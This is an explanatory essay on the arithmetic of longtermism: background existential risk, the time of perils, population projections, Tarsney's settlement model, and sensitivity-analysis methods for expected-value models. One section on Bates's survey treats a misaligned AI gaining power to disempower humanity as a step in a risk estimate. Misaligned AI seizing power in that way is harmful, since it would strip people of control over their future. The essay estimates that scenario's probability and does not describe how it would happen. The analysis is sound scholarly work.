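Thorstad starts from a claim that Bostrom made in 2013. If his estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth over a billion years is right, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, should be worth 100 million lives. This is right only if avoiding one catastrophe secures the whole billion years. But a catastrophe could happen in any of those ten million centuries. If the risk in each is r, the chance of surviving them all is

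(1 − r)^10,000,000

That chance reaches even 10^-8 only if r is no higher than about 1.8 × 10^-6. Thorstad gives a limit of 1.6 × 10^-6, but that value produces a chance of about 10^-7. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times either limit.

Defenders of Bostrom's estimate reply that people who lower the risk today don't also have to lower it in every later century. There only has to be some chance that later risk will be very low anyway, as it has been for nautiluses, which have survived for about 500 million years. They also object to the word "mistakes", because Bostrom's multiplication is correct and the dispute is about how dangerous later centuries will be.

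The objection to the word is fair, but the reply doesn't justify Bostrom's number. The same reduction in risk is worth 10 million lives if humanity has a 10% chance of reaching that kind of safety once it survives this century, about 100 if the chance is one in a million, and about 50 if there is no such chance and the risk stays at 20% per century.

### What other dangers do to a biosecurity estimate

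Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated how much it costs to save a year of life by making human extinction through disease less likely. Their formula is

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is $250 billion, their price for a century of health systems that meet international standards everywhere. N is the expected number of extinction-level biological catastrophes in a century, and L is the number of life-years each would destroy. They set L at 10^16, equivalent to a population of ten billion over a million years. R is the share of the risk that the spending removes, which they set at 1%.

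They estimate N in three ways. An informal survey at a 2008 conference gives 0.0005 to 0.02. An assessment of laboratory research gives 1.6 × 10^-6 to 8 × 10^-5, but it relies on a "somewhat arbitrary" guess that one pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe. Extrapolating from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks gives 5 × 10^-5 to 1.4 × 10^-4. At the low end of this last range, the programme saves 5 × 10^-5 × 10^16 × 0.01, or 5 billion life-years, at $50 each. At the high end, each life-year costs $18.

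Thorstad points out that people saved from a pandemic could still die out from something else. Let r be the total existential risk per century and b the biological part of it. If the programme removes 1% of b in every century, the number of life-years it adds is

10^12 × 0.01b / [r(r − 0.01b)]

where 10^12 is the number of life-years in a century. With b at 5 × 10^-5 and r at 20%, that comes to 12.5 million life-years, at $20,000 each. The table recomputes the costs for the estimate based on wars and terrorism, and the results match Thorstad's apart from rounding.

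| | Total risk of 1% per century | Total risk of 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Programme lowers biological risk in every century | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Programme lowers it in this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |

The top left cell is identical to the original estimate because life-years in the formula are proportional to about 1/r², which is 10,000 when r is 1%, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie happen to assume a future of 10,000 centuries. When r is 20%, 1/r² is only 25, so accounting for background risk raises the cost per life-year 400-fold.

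The bottom row is the fairer comparison, because $250 billion buys only one century of protection. All its costs are far above the $100 or so per life-year that Thorstad uses as a benchmark for the best global health charities, but no higher than the $100,000 that rich countries often accept for a year of healthy life.

For the survey-based estimate, Thorstad's tables start N at 0.005, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 0.0005. Correcting the error would strengthen Thorstad's case, because the cost at 20% risk would range from $50 to $2,000 instead of $50 to $200, assuming the programme works in every century.

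Thorstad also notes that N and L are not independent, since a more dangerous world has a shorter future. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with N at 0.02 and five centuries left, or safe, with N at 0.0001 and 10,000 centuries left. Multiplying the average N by the average duration overstates the expected loss about 90-fold. This is a mathematical error, and it deserves more attention than Thorstad gives it.

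The reply to the remaining criticism is that assuming a permanent risk of 20% per century is more contentious than assuming humanity will last as long as a typical mammal species. A 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would add 1.25 million years to humanity's expected future, more than the million years Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume in total. Their figure can therefore be a reasonable average even if humanity will probably last a much shorter time.

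### Why higher risk can weaken the case for reducing it

Thorstad's other paper, *High risk, low reward*, develops the point about background risk into a general argument. An earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), credits the basic model to Ord and Adamczewski. The model multiplies the value of a century, v, by the expected number of centuries to come, which depends on a constant risk r as in Adamczewski's formula:

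V = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only 4v if the risk is 20%, and 99v if it is 1%.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting the century itself, so the gain is fr × v/r, or fv. A higher risk makes the effort more likely to matter but shortens the future it saves, and the two effects cancel. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, and eliminating it is worth only v.

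If the effort instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, a higher risk estimate lowers its value. Removing one point is worth v when the risk is 1%, but only 0.05v when it is 20%. In this model, a high and permanent risk is therefore a reason to do something else, although people often cite high existential risk as a reason to work on it.

Assuming that the future grows more valuable makes cutting risk worth much more only when risk is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20% and about 50,000v when it is 0.2%. Lowering the risk in every future century also adds surprisingly little value if risk starts high. At a starting risk of 20%, a permanent cut of 90% is worth 45v.

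### Will the danger pass?

The large totals return if the danger is temporary. Many longtermists believe in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, in which technology has made humanity able to destroy itself before it has learned to manage the risk. Let the dangerous period last N centuries with a risk of r in each, and let the risk then fall permanently to s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

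fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is never more than v. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be enormous. The table shows the value of a 10% cut when r is 20%. The last row extends the paper's figures with the same formula.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
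|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 10 million | 160,000v | 27,000v | 3.7v |

(The paper's text gives 160 centuries of value for the top left cell, but its table and formula give 16.) The dangerous period has to be short, or humanity probably won't survive it, and the later risk also has to be extremely low.

*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. If countries united, for example, each would have reason to protect the world's population instead of just its own. But this would raise the stakes only twentyfold for a country with 5% of that population, and less than sevenfold for China or India, which each have more than 15%. The second reason comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety because extra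 consumption matters less to them. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in that model, whereas most pessimists blame new technology. The third reason is space settlement, which protects against asteroids. But Ord puts all natural risks at only one in 10,000 per century, out of a total risk of one in six, and a colony on Mars would be little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

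These are good reasons to doubt that the fall in risk is likely, though distant settlements around many stars would be harder to destroy than one on Mars. In a footnote, the paper sets aside the argument that matters most for comparing AI futures, which is that advanced AI will itself end the danger, for instance by putting one body in charge that can manage every other risk.

Even a small chance of a time of perils can greatly raise the value of reducing risk. Suppose someone gives it a 1% chance, with two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of one in ten million per century, and a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 1,600v, where v is the value of one century, compared with 0.1v if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

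### A shrinking population

Even a safe civilisation may not grow to fill the space available to it. Thorstad notes that women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and that demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then decline. Geruso and Spears, whose projections Thorstad uses, find that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, whereas MacAskill had imagined 50 million billion future people on Earth.

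The total is so small because each generation is a fixed fraction of the one before, which makes the sum finite. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to stay steady, so at 1.66 each generation is about 79% as large as the last. All the generations together come to 1/(1 − 0.79), or about 4.8, times the first. If the first has 4 billion people, the total is about 19 billion, however long humanity survives.

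Groups that have many children might eventually reverse the decline in fertility. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children don't reliably adopt their parents' views on family size. Technology might also make it easier to raise children, but washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline. Defenders of the original estimates answer that although carrying capacity is a rough guide to long-term population, it is better than projecting today's fertility over millions of years. The projections make it look much less certain that Earth will be full of people for a billion years, but a trend that began a few generations ago is weak evidence about population in the year 100,000.

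Fertility rates also don't predict the number of digital minds. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of the population estimates because it is unclear whether they are possible, likely or valuable, and because their numbers may change completely differently from human populations. But he accepts that digital populations designed to value expansion might be far more likely than humans to approach carrying capacity. Anyone who wants a huge future population might therefore put the development and safety of digital minds ahead of human welfare, and Thorstad leaves readers to judge this implication. The demographic objection is weakest against the largest totals, most of which count digital minds.

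### When later events erase the effect

Thorstad's simple model fixes the value of a century. Tarsney's more detailed model in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* lets civilisation spread and accounts for how long the effect of an action today would last. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on a health programme that produces 10,000 QALYs (years of life in full health) with spending it to slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

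Tarsney estimates the size of the effect by supposing that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise that chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10^16 hours of work available, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10^-14. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since the first few people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the average.

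After a thousand years, settlers leave Earth in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they hold grows with the cube of time. Each star supports 300 million people, and Earth supports 6 billion. The benefit of having survived lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event. Such an event might be a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation anyway. It might also be the rise of another species, or the arrival of aliens, that would have filled the gap if humanity had died out. If these events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). The expected value of the $1 million is

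2 × 10^-14 × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × stars settled by t) × e^(−rt) dt

The exponential decay eventually outweighs the cubic growth, at a time that depends on r. While settlement stays within the Milky Way, the value from other stars is proportional to 1/r⁴, so dividing r by 10 multiplies that value by 10,000. Reducing existential risk beats the health programme if r is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. If humanity never leaves the Solar System, r must be below 0.000000012 per year, which is about 11,000 times lower.

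Thorstad thinks Tarsney assumes that settlers spread too fast. If each colony takes a thousand years to mature before it sends settlers to the next star, five light-years away, expansion averages half a per cent of the speed of light. The threshold for r then falls to 0.0000145 per year. At Tarsney's original threshold, the health programme would be about 4,700 times better by his formula, although Thorstad's figure is 500.

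So far, each input has had a single value. Tarsney then asks what happens if the reader gives optimistic assumptions only a very small credence:

- one in 1,000 that humanity settles the stars at all
- one in 1,000 that r is one in a million per year or less
- one in 100 that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light or faster
- one in a million that Dyson spheres power about 10^24 happy lives around each star

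With these credences, the $1 million is worth at least 160 billion times as much as the health programme. Almost all of that value comes from worlds with settlement, a low r and Dyson spheres, which together have a probability of one in a trillion. The money has a 2 × 10^-14 chance of preventing extinction, so the chance that it does so in one of these worlds is about 2 × 10^-26.

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives if we maximise expected value, but that it may depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, which many people think we may ignore. More optimistic readers can avoid much of this problem. If $1 million lowers the risk by 10^-7 and the other assumptions are each more likely than not, the probability of such a payoff is about 10^-8. But precise credences are hard to defend. One reviewer suggested that the chance of Dyson spheres might be as low as 10^-1000,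 which would make their contribution to the expected value negligible. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

### Can the assumptions be tested?

Disagreements that wide lead some critics to reject the whole exercise. Masrani objects in *A case against strong longtermism* that population assumptions are too easy to change, and Ben Chugg makes the same objection while defending the essay in the discussion below it. If a critic shows that a project is 1,000 times less likely to work than its supporters thought, the supporters can keep their conclusion by assuming a population 1,000 times larger, which no observation rules out. Masrani also accuses longtermists of "equating made up numbers to real data" when they compare AI safety with bednets, and proposes comparing subjective probabilities only with other subjective probabilities.

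One commenter replied that Greaves and MacAskill had simplified their example for philosophers, and that nobody should make decisions by literally averaging the number of future lives. On this reading, the figures illustrate the qualitative claim that the long-term effects of our actions matter more than the short-term ones. That claim would hold even if we capped the size of the future. Chugg answered that the paper does not present its figures as a toy example, and that donors were already giving millions to AI safety.

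Chugg is right that Greaves and MacAskill's conclusion depends on their figures. Whether long-term effects matter more than short-term ones depends on how large they are and how well we can influence them, and in their own pessimistic case, bednets have the higher expected value. Their conclusion would still hold under a population cap only if the cap were high enough.

Masrani's proposed rule is too broad, because it would stop a government from comparing a vaccine with a known success rate to defences against a flood that has never happened. As the commenter pointed out, traders routinely use subjective probabilities successfully. But traders soon learn how good their probabilities were, which nobody alive can do for a forecast that 10^24 people will be born.

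Masrani and Chugg also argue that expected values over the future are undefined, because the set of possible futures is infinite and has no natural probability measure. Another commenter replied that the same argument would make it impossible to estimate how many guests will come to a party, which also has infinitely many possible outcomes because a guest might shout any whole number. To plan the party, we need probabilities only for the number of guests, and a longtermist likewise needs them only for a few properties of the future, such as its population. This seems to answer the mathematical objection, but choosing those probabilities is still much harder for the distant future than for a party.

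Critics are partly right that the inputs can't be tested. Observation can narrow some of them, such as the power a digital mind needs, but it cannot show within anyone's lifetime whether civilisation will last a billion years.

### Are the corrections large enough?

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, accepts much of Thorstad's reasoning but argues that it lowers the value of preventing extinction by only a few orders of magnitude, when dozens are at stake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach near-zero risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy it first. These doubts reduce the value by a factor of 100. If there is also only a 1% chance that people will try to fill space with happy minds, the value falls by another factor of 100. With a 1% credence in 10^30 future lives, these reductions leave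 10^24 expected lives, and lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion is still worth 10^15 lives.

Thorstad's own corrections are much larger than that. A constant risk of 20% per century reduces Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 lives on Earth to 4 × 10^9, and Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10^36 lives in the Milky Way to 4 × 10^25. The second figure is still an overestimate, because it assumes the galaxy is full from the start. Settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need 1.3 million years to reach its far edge, and with a 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving that long is about 10^-1260.

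Thorstad and Bentham's Bulldog reach such different numbers because Thorstad works out what follows if the risk stays high, whereas Bentham's Bulldog averages over the possibility that it doesn't. Averaging is correct for anyone who maximises expected value. Compared with certainty, a 1% credence in permanent safety lowers the expected value by only two orders of magnitude, however bleak the other 99% looks. To keep the total small, a critic would need a credence close to zero in a long, safe future, and Thorstad's arguments against the time of perils hypothesis are not strong enough to justify that.

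Dense digital populations could produce a large total even without permanent safety. Newberry estimates that the Sun could support 10^23 digital lives per century. If such a population existed now and faced a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected number of future lives would be 4 × 10^23. If it took ten centuries to build under the same risk, the figure would fall to about 4 × 10^22, which is still more than a trillion times today's population. Thorstad's corrections for risk therefore reduce estimates that rely on a long future more than those that rely on having many minds per star soon.

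Bentham's Bulldog says that even 10^52 future people is an underestimate, because some unknown technology might double the number of minds with each fixed addition of energy. A one-in-a-trillion chance of that would be enough to outweigh every other estimate. Masrani and Chugg object to this kind of reasoning. Once an argument allows such possibilities, no correction, however large, could change its conclusion, and the published population figures no longer matter.

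A commenter on the reply accepted that its arithmetic might work but said the case for reducing existential risk had changed a lot. The case originally rested on the claims that some technologies are dangerous and that the future could hold a vast number of people. It now also assumes that a technology, probably superintelligent AI, can remove nearly all other risks, and that civilisation will then choose to become enormous. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible have little reason to accept the new version, and the commenter knew of hardly any published estimates that account for all these complications.

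## How should a model's sensitivity to its inputs be tested?

Many disputes over these models began when a critic changed one input in someone else's calculation and the conclusion changed too. Sensitivity analysis systematically tests how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the output is overall. Sensitivity analysis then traces that uncertainty to particular inputs.

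In the earlier invented example, either biological humans (A) or tiny digital minds (B) settle the stars. For simplicity, A's expected value stays fixed here at 9 × 10^10 per star. B's inputs were a probability of 0.001, a population density of 10^23 and a value per being of 10^-6, which made its expected value about 1,100 times A's. In this example, the modeller thinks the probability could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, the density by a factor of 100, and the value per being by a factor of 10,000.

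### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test is to move each input to the ends of its range while holding the others at their central values. A slightly stronger test is to find the input value at which the ranking reverses.

| Input to Future B | Range | B's value as a multiple of A's | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10^-4 to 10^-2 | 110 to 11,000 | 9 × 10^-7 |
| Beings per star | 10^21 to 10^25 | 11 to 110,000 | 9 × 10^19 |
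| Value per being | 10^-10 to 10^-2 | 0.11 to 11 million | 9 × 10^-10 |

Only the value per being can put A ahead on its own, but the other two inputs also matter, which a modeller who varied each input separately might miss. When both are at the bottom of their ranges, B's lead shrinks to a factor of 1.1, and lowering the value per being from 10^-6 to just under 9 × 10^-7 is enough to reverse the ranking.

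Break-even values are useful because readers don't have to accept the modeller's ranges. Anyone who has a view about the worth of a digital mind can compare it with the break-even value of 9 × 10^-10. Dickens ran this kind of test on how little a hen's suffering would have to count before malaria nets beat cage campaigns. But each break-even value still assumes that the other inputs are right.

Saltelli and colleagues use a box to explain the weakness of one-at-a-time testing. If each input's range is one side of the box, the test moves only along lines through the centre and never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. Every point tested lies inside the largest ball that fits in the box. With three inputs the ball fills about half the box, but with ten it fills only 0.25%, so the test leaves more than 99.75% of the combinations unexplored.

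Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, published from 2012 onwards. Of the sensitivity analyses whose method they could identify, 42% changed one input at a time. The share is 34% if the total includes papers with an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. The method is adequate for a linear model, in which an input has the same effect whatever the values of the others, but only 7% of the models were clearly linear. They suggest that modellers like the method because it is easy to interpret, and because changing all the inputs at once may produce an embarrassingly wide range of results.

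For the two invented futures, a careful modeller could find the problematic combination of inputs by adding up each input's separate effect in orders of magnitude. This shortcut fails for a model that sums several scenarios, as most models of the long-term future do.

### Sampling all the inputs together

Monte Carlo simulation, the method used in Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, draws all the inputs at random many times. If the three inputs are independent and every order of magnitude within each range is equally likely, Future A comes out ahead in about 14% of draws. The results range from A leading by a factor of 9,000 to B leading by a factor of 11 billion.

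In the median draw, B is still ahead by a factor of 1,100, but the mean of the ratio is about 14 million. Draws in which the value per being exceeds 10^-3 make up one eighth of the total and supply 90% of that mean. Someone who maximises expected value would go by the mean, and so would rely mostly on the top eighth of a range that the modeller guessed.

Sampling also helps modellers find mistakes in a model. Saltelli and colleagues report that varying all the inputs at once usually reveals some, because unusual combinations make the model crash or give absurd answers.

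### Sharing out the variation

The strongest of the four methods measures how much of the output's variation each input causes. It goes back to the mathematician Ilya Sobol', whose work Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026), in *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)*, describe as a cornerstone of the field. The first-order Sobol index of an input X is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the output and Var is its variance, a measure of spread. To calculate the index, one fixes X, averages the output over all the other inputs, and records how much that average moves as X runs through its range. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody learned the true value of X. A second index, the total index, also counts the variation that X causes in combination with other inputs.

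| Input to Future B | Share of variance in orders of magnitude | First-order share, plain ratio | Total share, plain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 1% | 58% |
| Beings per star | 19% | 4% | 79% |
| Value per being | 76% | 8% | 90% |

The first column of percentages is for B's lead in orders of magnitude. Its shares add up to 100%, and value per being accounts for most of the uncertainty. The other two columns are for the lead as an ordinary ratio. The first-order shares there add up to only 13%, because the ratio becomes enormous only when several inputs are high together. The total shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.

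Both sets of figures describe the same beliefs. Orders of magnitude better show which input decides the ranking, while the plain ratio is closer to what an expected value calculation uses. An analyst who reports that one input "explains 76% of the uncertainty" without giving the scale therefore leaves out important information.

### Why single numbers can mislead

Fermi once asked why, in a galaxy with so many stars, nobody has seen any sign of aliens. The Drake equation is the usual way to estimate how many civilisations to expect. It multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the puzzle comes largely from using a single number for each factor.

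"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which the chance of intelligent life at any star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its average, 0.1, makes that chance one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10^-44. But drawing the nine factors at random leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

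In the Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues model the rate at which life begins as a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32, and there is a 52% chance that the number is below one. When they set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic value in the literature, that chance falls only to 41%, so one very uncertain input is enough to produce a large chance of a number below one.

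The expected number of civilisations in the toy example is 100 whether the inputs are single numbers or distributions. For independent inputs, the mean of a product equals the product of the means, so using distributions changes the chance of an empty galaxy but not the expected number of civilisations. A modeller who wants an expected value therefore doesn't need distributions if the single numbers are already means. Single numbers are usually medians or best guesses, though, and the true mean can then be far higher.

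### Does uncertainty make AI risk smaller?

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates (2022) applied this method to the chance that an out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe, assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence. Bates adapted six steps from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, and the catastrophe occurs only if all six happen. One is that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI, and another is that a misaligned AI gains enough power to disempower humanity.

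Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. A program then made 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each by picking a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplying the six answers. About half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher.

The headline figure was 1.6%, even though the respondents put the risk at 23.2% on average when Bates asked them directly. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability to odds, averages the logarithms, and converts the result back. Other ways of combining the same answers give very different figures:

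| Method of combining the answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average answer for each step, multiplied | 18.7% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, simple mean | 17.3% |
| Synthetic forecasts, simple mean | 9.65% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Synthetic forecasts, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Averaging the same 5,000 forecasts with the geometric mean of odds instead of the arithmetic mean lowers the estimated risk from 9.65% to 1.6%. Several readers objected to using the geometric mean. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world with a 1% risk of catastrophe and a world with a 49% risk. The chance of catastrophe is then 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the 25% figure.

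Bates replied that the geometric mean is a reasonable default for combining different people's forecasts, and one reader cited two large comparisons in which it outperformed the simple mean. But Bates presents the 5,000 forecasts as possible worlds, and a method that works well for pooling opinions can still be wrong for averaging over possible worlds. In an expected value calculation, uncertainty about the six steps doesn't by itself reduce the risk.

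Bates cared more about the spread than the headline figure. If some worlds are nearly safe and others extremely dangerous, funders should try to find out which kind we live in, and Bates thought the most informative step was whether people could contain a misaligned AI. This is good advice if the spread describes the world. However, a survey can't distinguish someone who thinks survival depends on a coin toss from someone who thinks the risk is either 1% or 99% and doesn't know which, because both answer 50%. Only the second person has reason to expect research to settle the question.

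*A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes another model built on Carlsmith's steps. It handles this better by separating uncertainty about the outcome from variation among experts. On AI risk, one expert might give a step a 15% probability while another gives it 80%, a gap that would be unusual between two weather forecasters.

The headline estimate is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, as one reader suggested, raised the geometric mean to about 7%. Other readers objected to the six steps, because a model with several separate routes to catastrophe would probably produce a higher risk estimate. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports that the essay won a $25,000 third prize in 2023 and that the judges don't endorse every argument in the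 winning entries.

### The trap in wide distributions

Probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits how far a few high draws can raise an average. Population densities and conversion rates have no such convenient limit. Modellers often describe them with a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is s orders of magnitude, then

mean / median = exp((s × ln 10)² / 2)

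The last column gives the chance that a single draw lands in the region that supplies the top half of the mean.

| s | Mean divided by median | Chance of a draw from the region supplying half the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1 in 94 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
| 3 | 2 × 10^10 | 1 in 400 billion |

A modeller can therefore multiply an expected value by billions without changing the median, just by stating more uncertainty. Suppose one project has a median value of 100 with s equal to 1, and another has a median of 1 with s equal to 2. The second project's median is 100 times lower than the first's, but its mean is 28 times higher.

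People are not good at judging such widths. When s is 2, the true value has a 90% chance of lying within about 3.3 orders of magnitude of the median. Few modellers could explain why they chose 3.3 and not 4.3, yet moving to 4.3 multiplies the mean by about 1,700.

Simulation can hide the problem. Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model uses 150,000 draws. If that many draws were taken from a lognormal input with s equal to 2, on average only 0.3 of them would fall in the region that supplies half the input's mean. Most runs would give a mean that is much too low, and an occasional run would give one that is much too high. With s equal to 3, no practical number of random draws would give an accurate mean.

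An upper limit on the input makes the mean smaller and more stable, but the mean then depends heavily on where the limit is set. With s equal to 3, ruling out values more than ten orders of magnitude above the median removes only about one draw in 2,300, yet it lowers the mean from 2 × 10^10 times the median to about 4 million times. A physical limit, such as the energy a star gives off, is a good reason for a cut-off, but without one the modeller is guessing the limit instead of the width.

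### Inputs that move together

Multiplying separate averages gives the wrong expected value when inputs are correlated, as with population and quality of life in Adamczewski's formula. The product can be too high or too low. Suppose a civilisation is equally likely to settle one star or a million, and each star is equally likely to hold 10^10 or 10^16 beings. The separate averages are about 5 × 10^5 stars and 5 × 10^15 beings per star, and their product is 2.5 × 10^21 beings. If the two large values always occur together, the true average is about 5 × 10^21. If each large value always occurs with the other input's small value, the true average is 10^16.

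If the same technology makes both wide settlement and dense populations possible, the two high values occur together. The expected population is then half of 10^22, or 5 × 10^21, which is twice the product of the averages. If instead the civilisations that spread widely are the ones that stay sparse, the population is 10^16 in both states, and the product of the averages is 250,000 times too high.

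Positive correlation has a larger effect when the favourable state is rare. If the state with a million stars and 10^16 beings per star has a one-in-1,000 chance, the expected population is 10^19. Multiplying the separate averages gives 10^16, which is too low by a factor of 1,000 because it counts the one-in-1,000 chance twice.

Bates's survey shows a similar effect in real answers. People who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others, and mixing their answers broke that link, which lowered the simple mean from 17.3% to 9.65%. One reader gave an extreme example in which one person answers 10% for all six steps and another answers 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a program instead picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6%. Bates acknowledges that the method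 is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", but found the correlations in the survey too weak to overturn the general result.

Modellers can avoid the error by sampling a scenario first and then the inputs that belong to it. They can also add a common cause, such as the level of technology reached, that influences several inputs. Neither method determines how strong the correlation is, so its strength is another input to test.

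### What published models report

Some of the most detailed recent tests come from models that predict when AI will reach certain abilities, which is an easier question than what a future is worth. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses Monte Carlo simulation and includes some correlations, such as between how quickly AIs improve at coding and at choosing research directions. The AI Futures Project, which built the model, states that only some of the inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses, which users can change on a website.

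The AI Futures Project's model extrapolates the length of the software tasks that AIs can complete. One of its makers found that assuming exponential growth instead of faster-than-exponential growth delayed the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Using the faster growth rate of recent years brought the date forward to 2030. The project reports that improvements to the model since April 2025 had changed its forecast more than new evidence had.

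METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses only eight parameters, in response to the complexity of that model, which has 33. It notes that one of the 33, which controls whether growth in task length speeds up, could move the forecast date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. For its own model, METR plots the median date against each input while drawing the others at random. This is much better than holding the others fixed, and is close to computing a first-order Sobol index.

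The two inputs that mattered most were how quickly further software progress becomes harder and how large an improvement AI needs to automate more of the work. Setting the first close to the top of its range moved the date only to 2034. METR concludes that the date would move past 2036 only if both were high, a combination that testing one input at a time would miss. But the simulation draws the model's main uncertain quantities independently, and METR describes their ranges as "basically educated guesses".

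Models that put a value on the future are usually tested less, though Jones ran 10 million simulations of spending on AI safety. Growiec and Prettner tabulate how much consumption a planner would give up to avoid extinction. They vary the growth rate and the planner's impatience together, then repeat this for other levels of risk. This tests some combinations of inputs, but in one case they chose a very small risk because it let their numerical method fill in the whole table. MacAskill and Trammell give three pairs of values for Surviving and Flourishing, and Rethink Priorities is still preparing a detailed analysis of its 14-worldview model.

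A good report would state the range of each input and whether it comes from data, an argument or a guess. It would give the break-even values, then the results of sampling all the inputs together with whatever correlations the modeller believes they have. Those results should include the mean, the median, how often the ranking reverses and how much of the mean comes from the top 1% of draws. If the report includes Sobol indices, it should give the scale. The modeller should also repeat the analysis with wider and narrower distributions, because the width may matter more than any central estimate.

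Someone other than the modeller should check the input ranges. Saltelli and colleagues recommend looking for uncertainties that a modeller has deflated or inflated, and warn that people may narrow their ranges to make a result look usable. In expected value models of the future, widening a range can also help produce the result a modeller wants, because widening a lognormal distribution around a fixed median raises its mean.

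## Can an estimate be corrected for the chance that its model is wrong?

Sensitivity analysis shows how much a model's inputs matter, but the model's structure may be wrong too. Changing the numbers in Dickens's spreadsheet would not have revealed that it left out universes with both biological and machine life. Because modelers can't enter a range for a mistake they haven't noticed, several people have proposed ways to correct the final estimate instead.

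### Tiny probabilities and fallible arguments

Suppose a safety report puts the chance that an experiment will cause a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

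If the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is one in 1,000, then the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the chance of catastrophe. That possibility accounts for nearly all of the total, which is about 1,000 times the report's figure.

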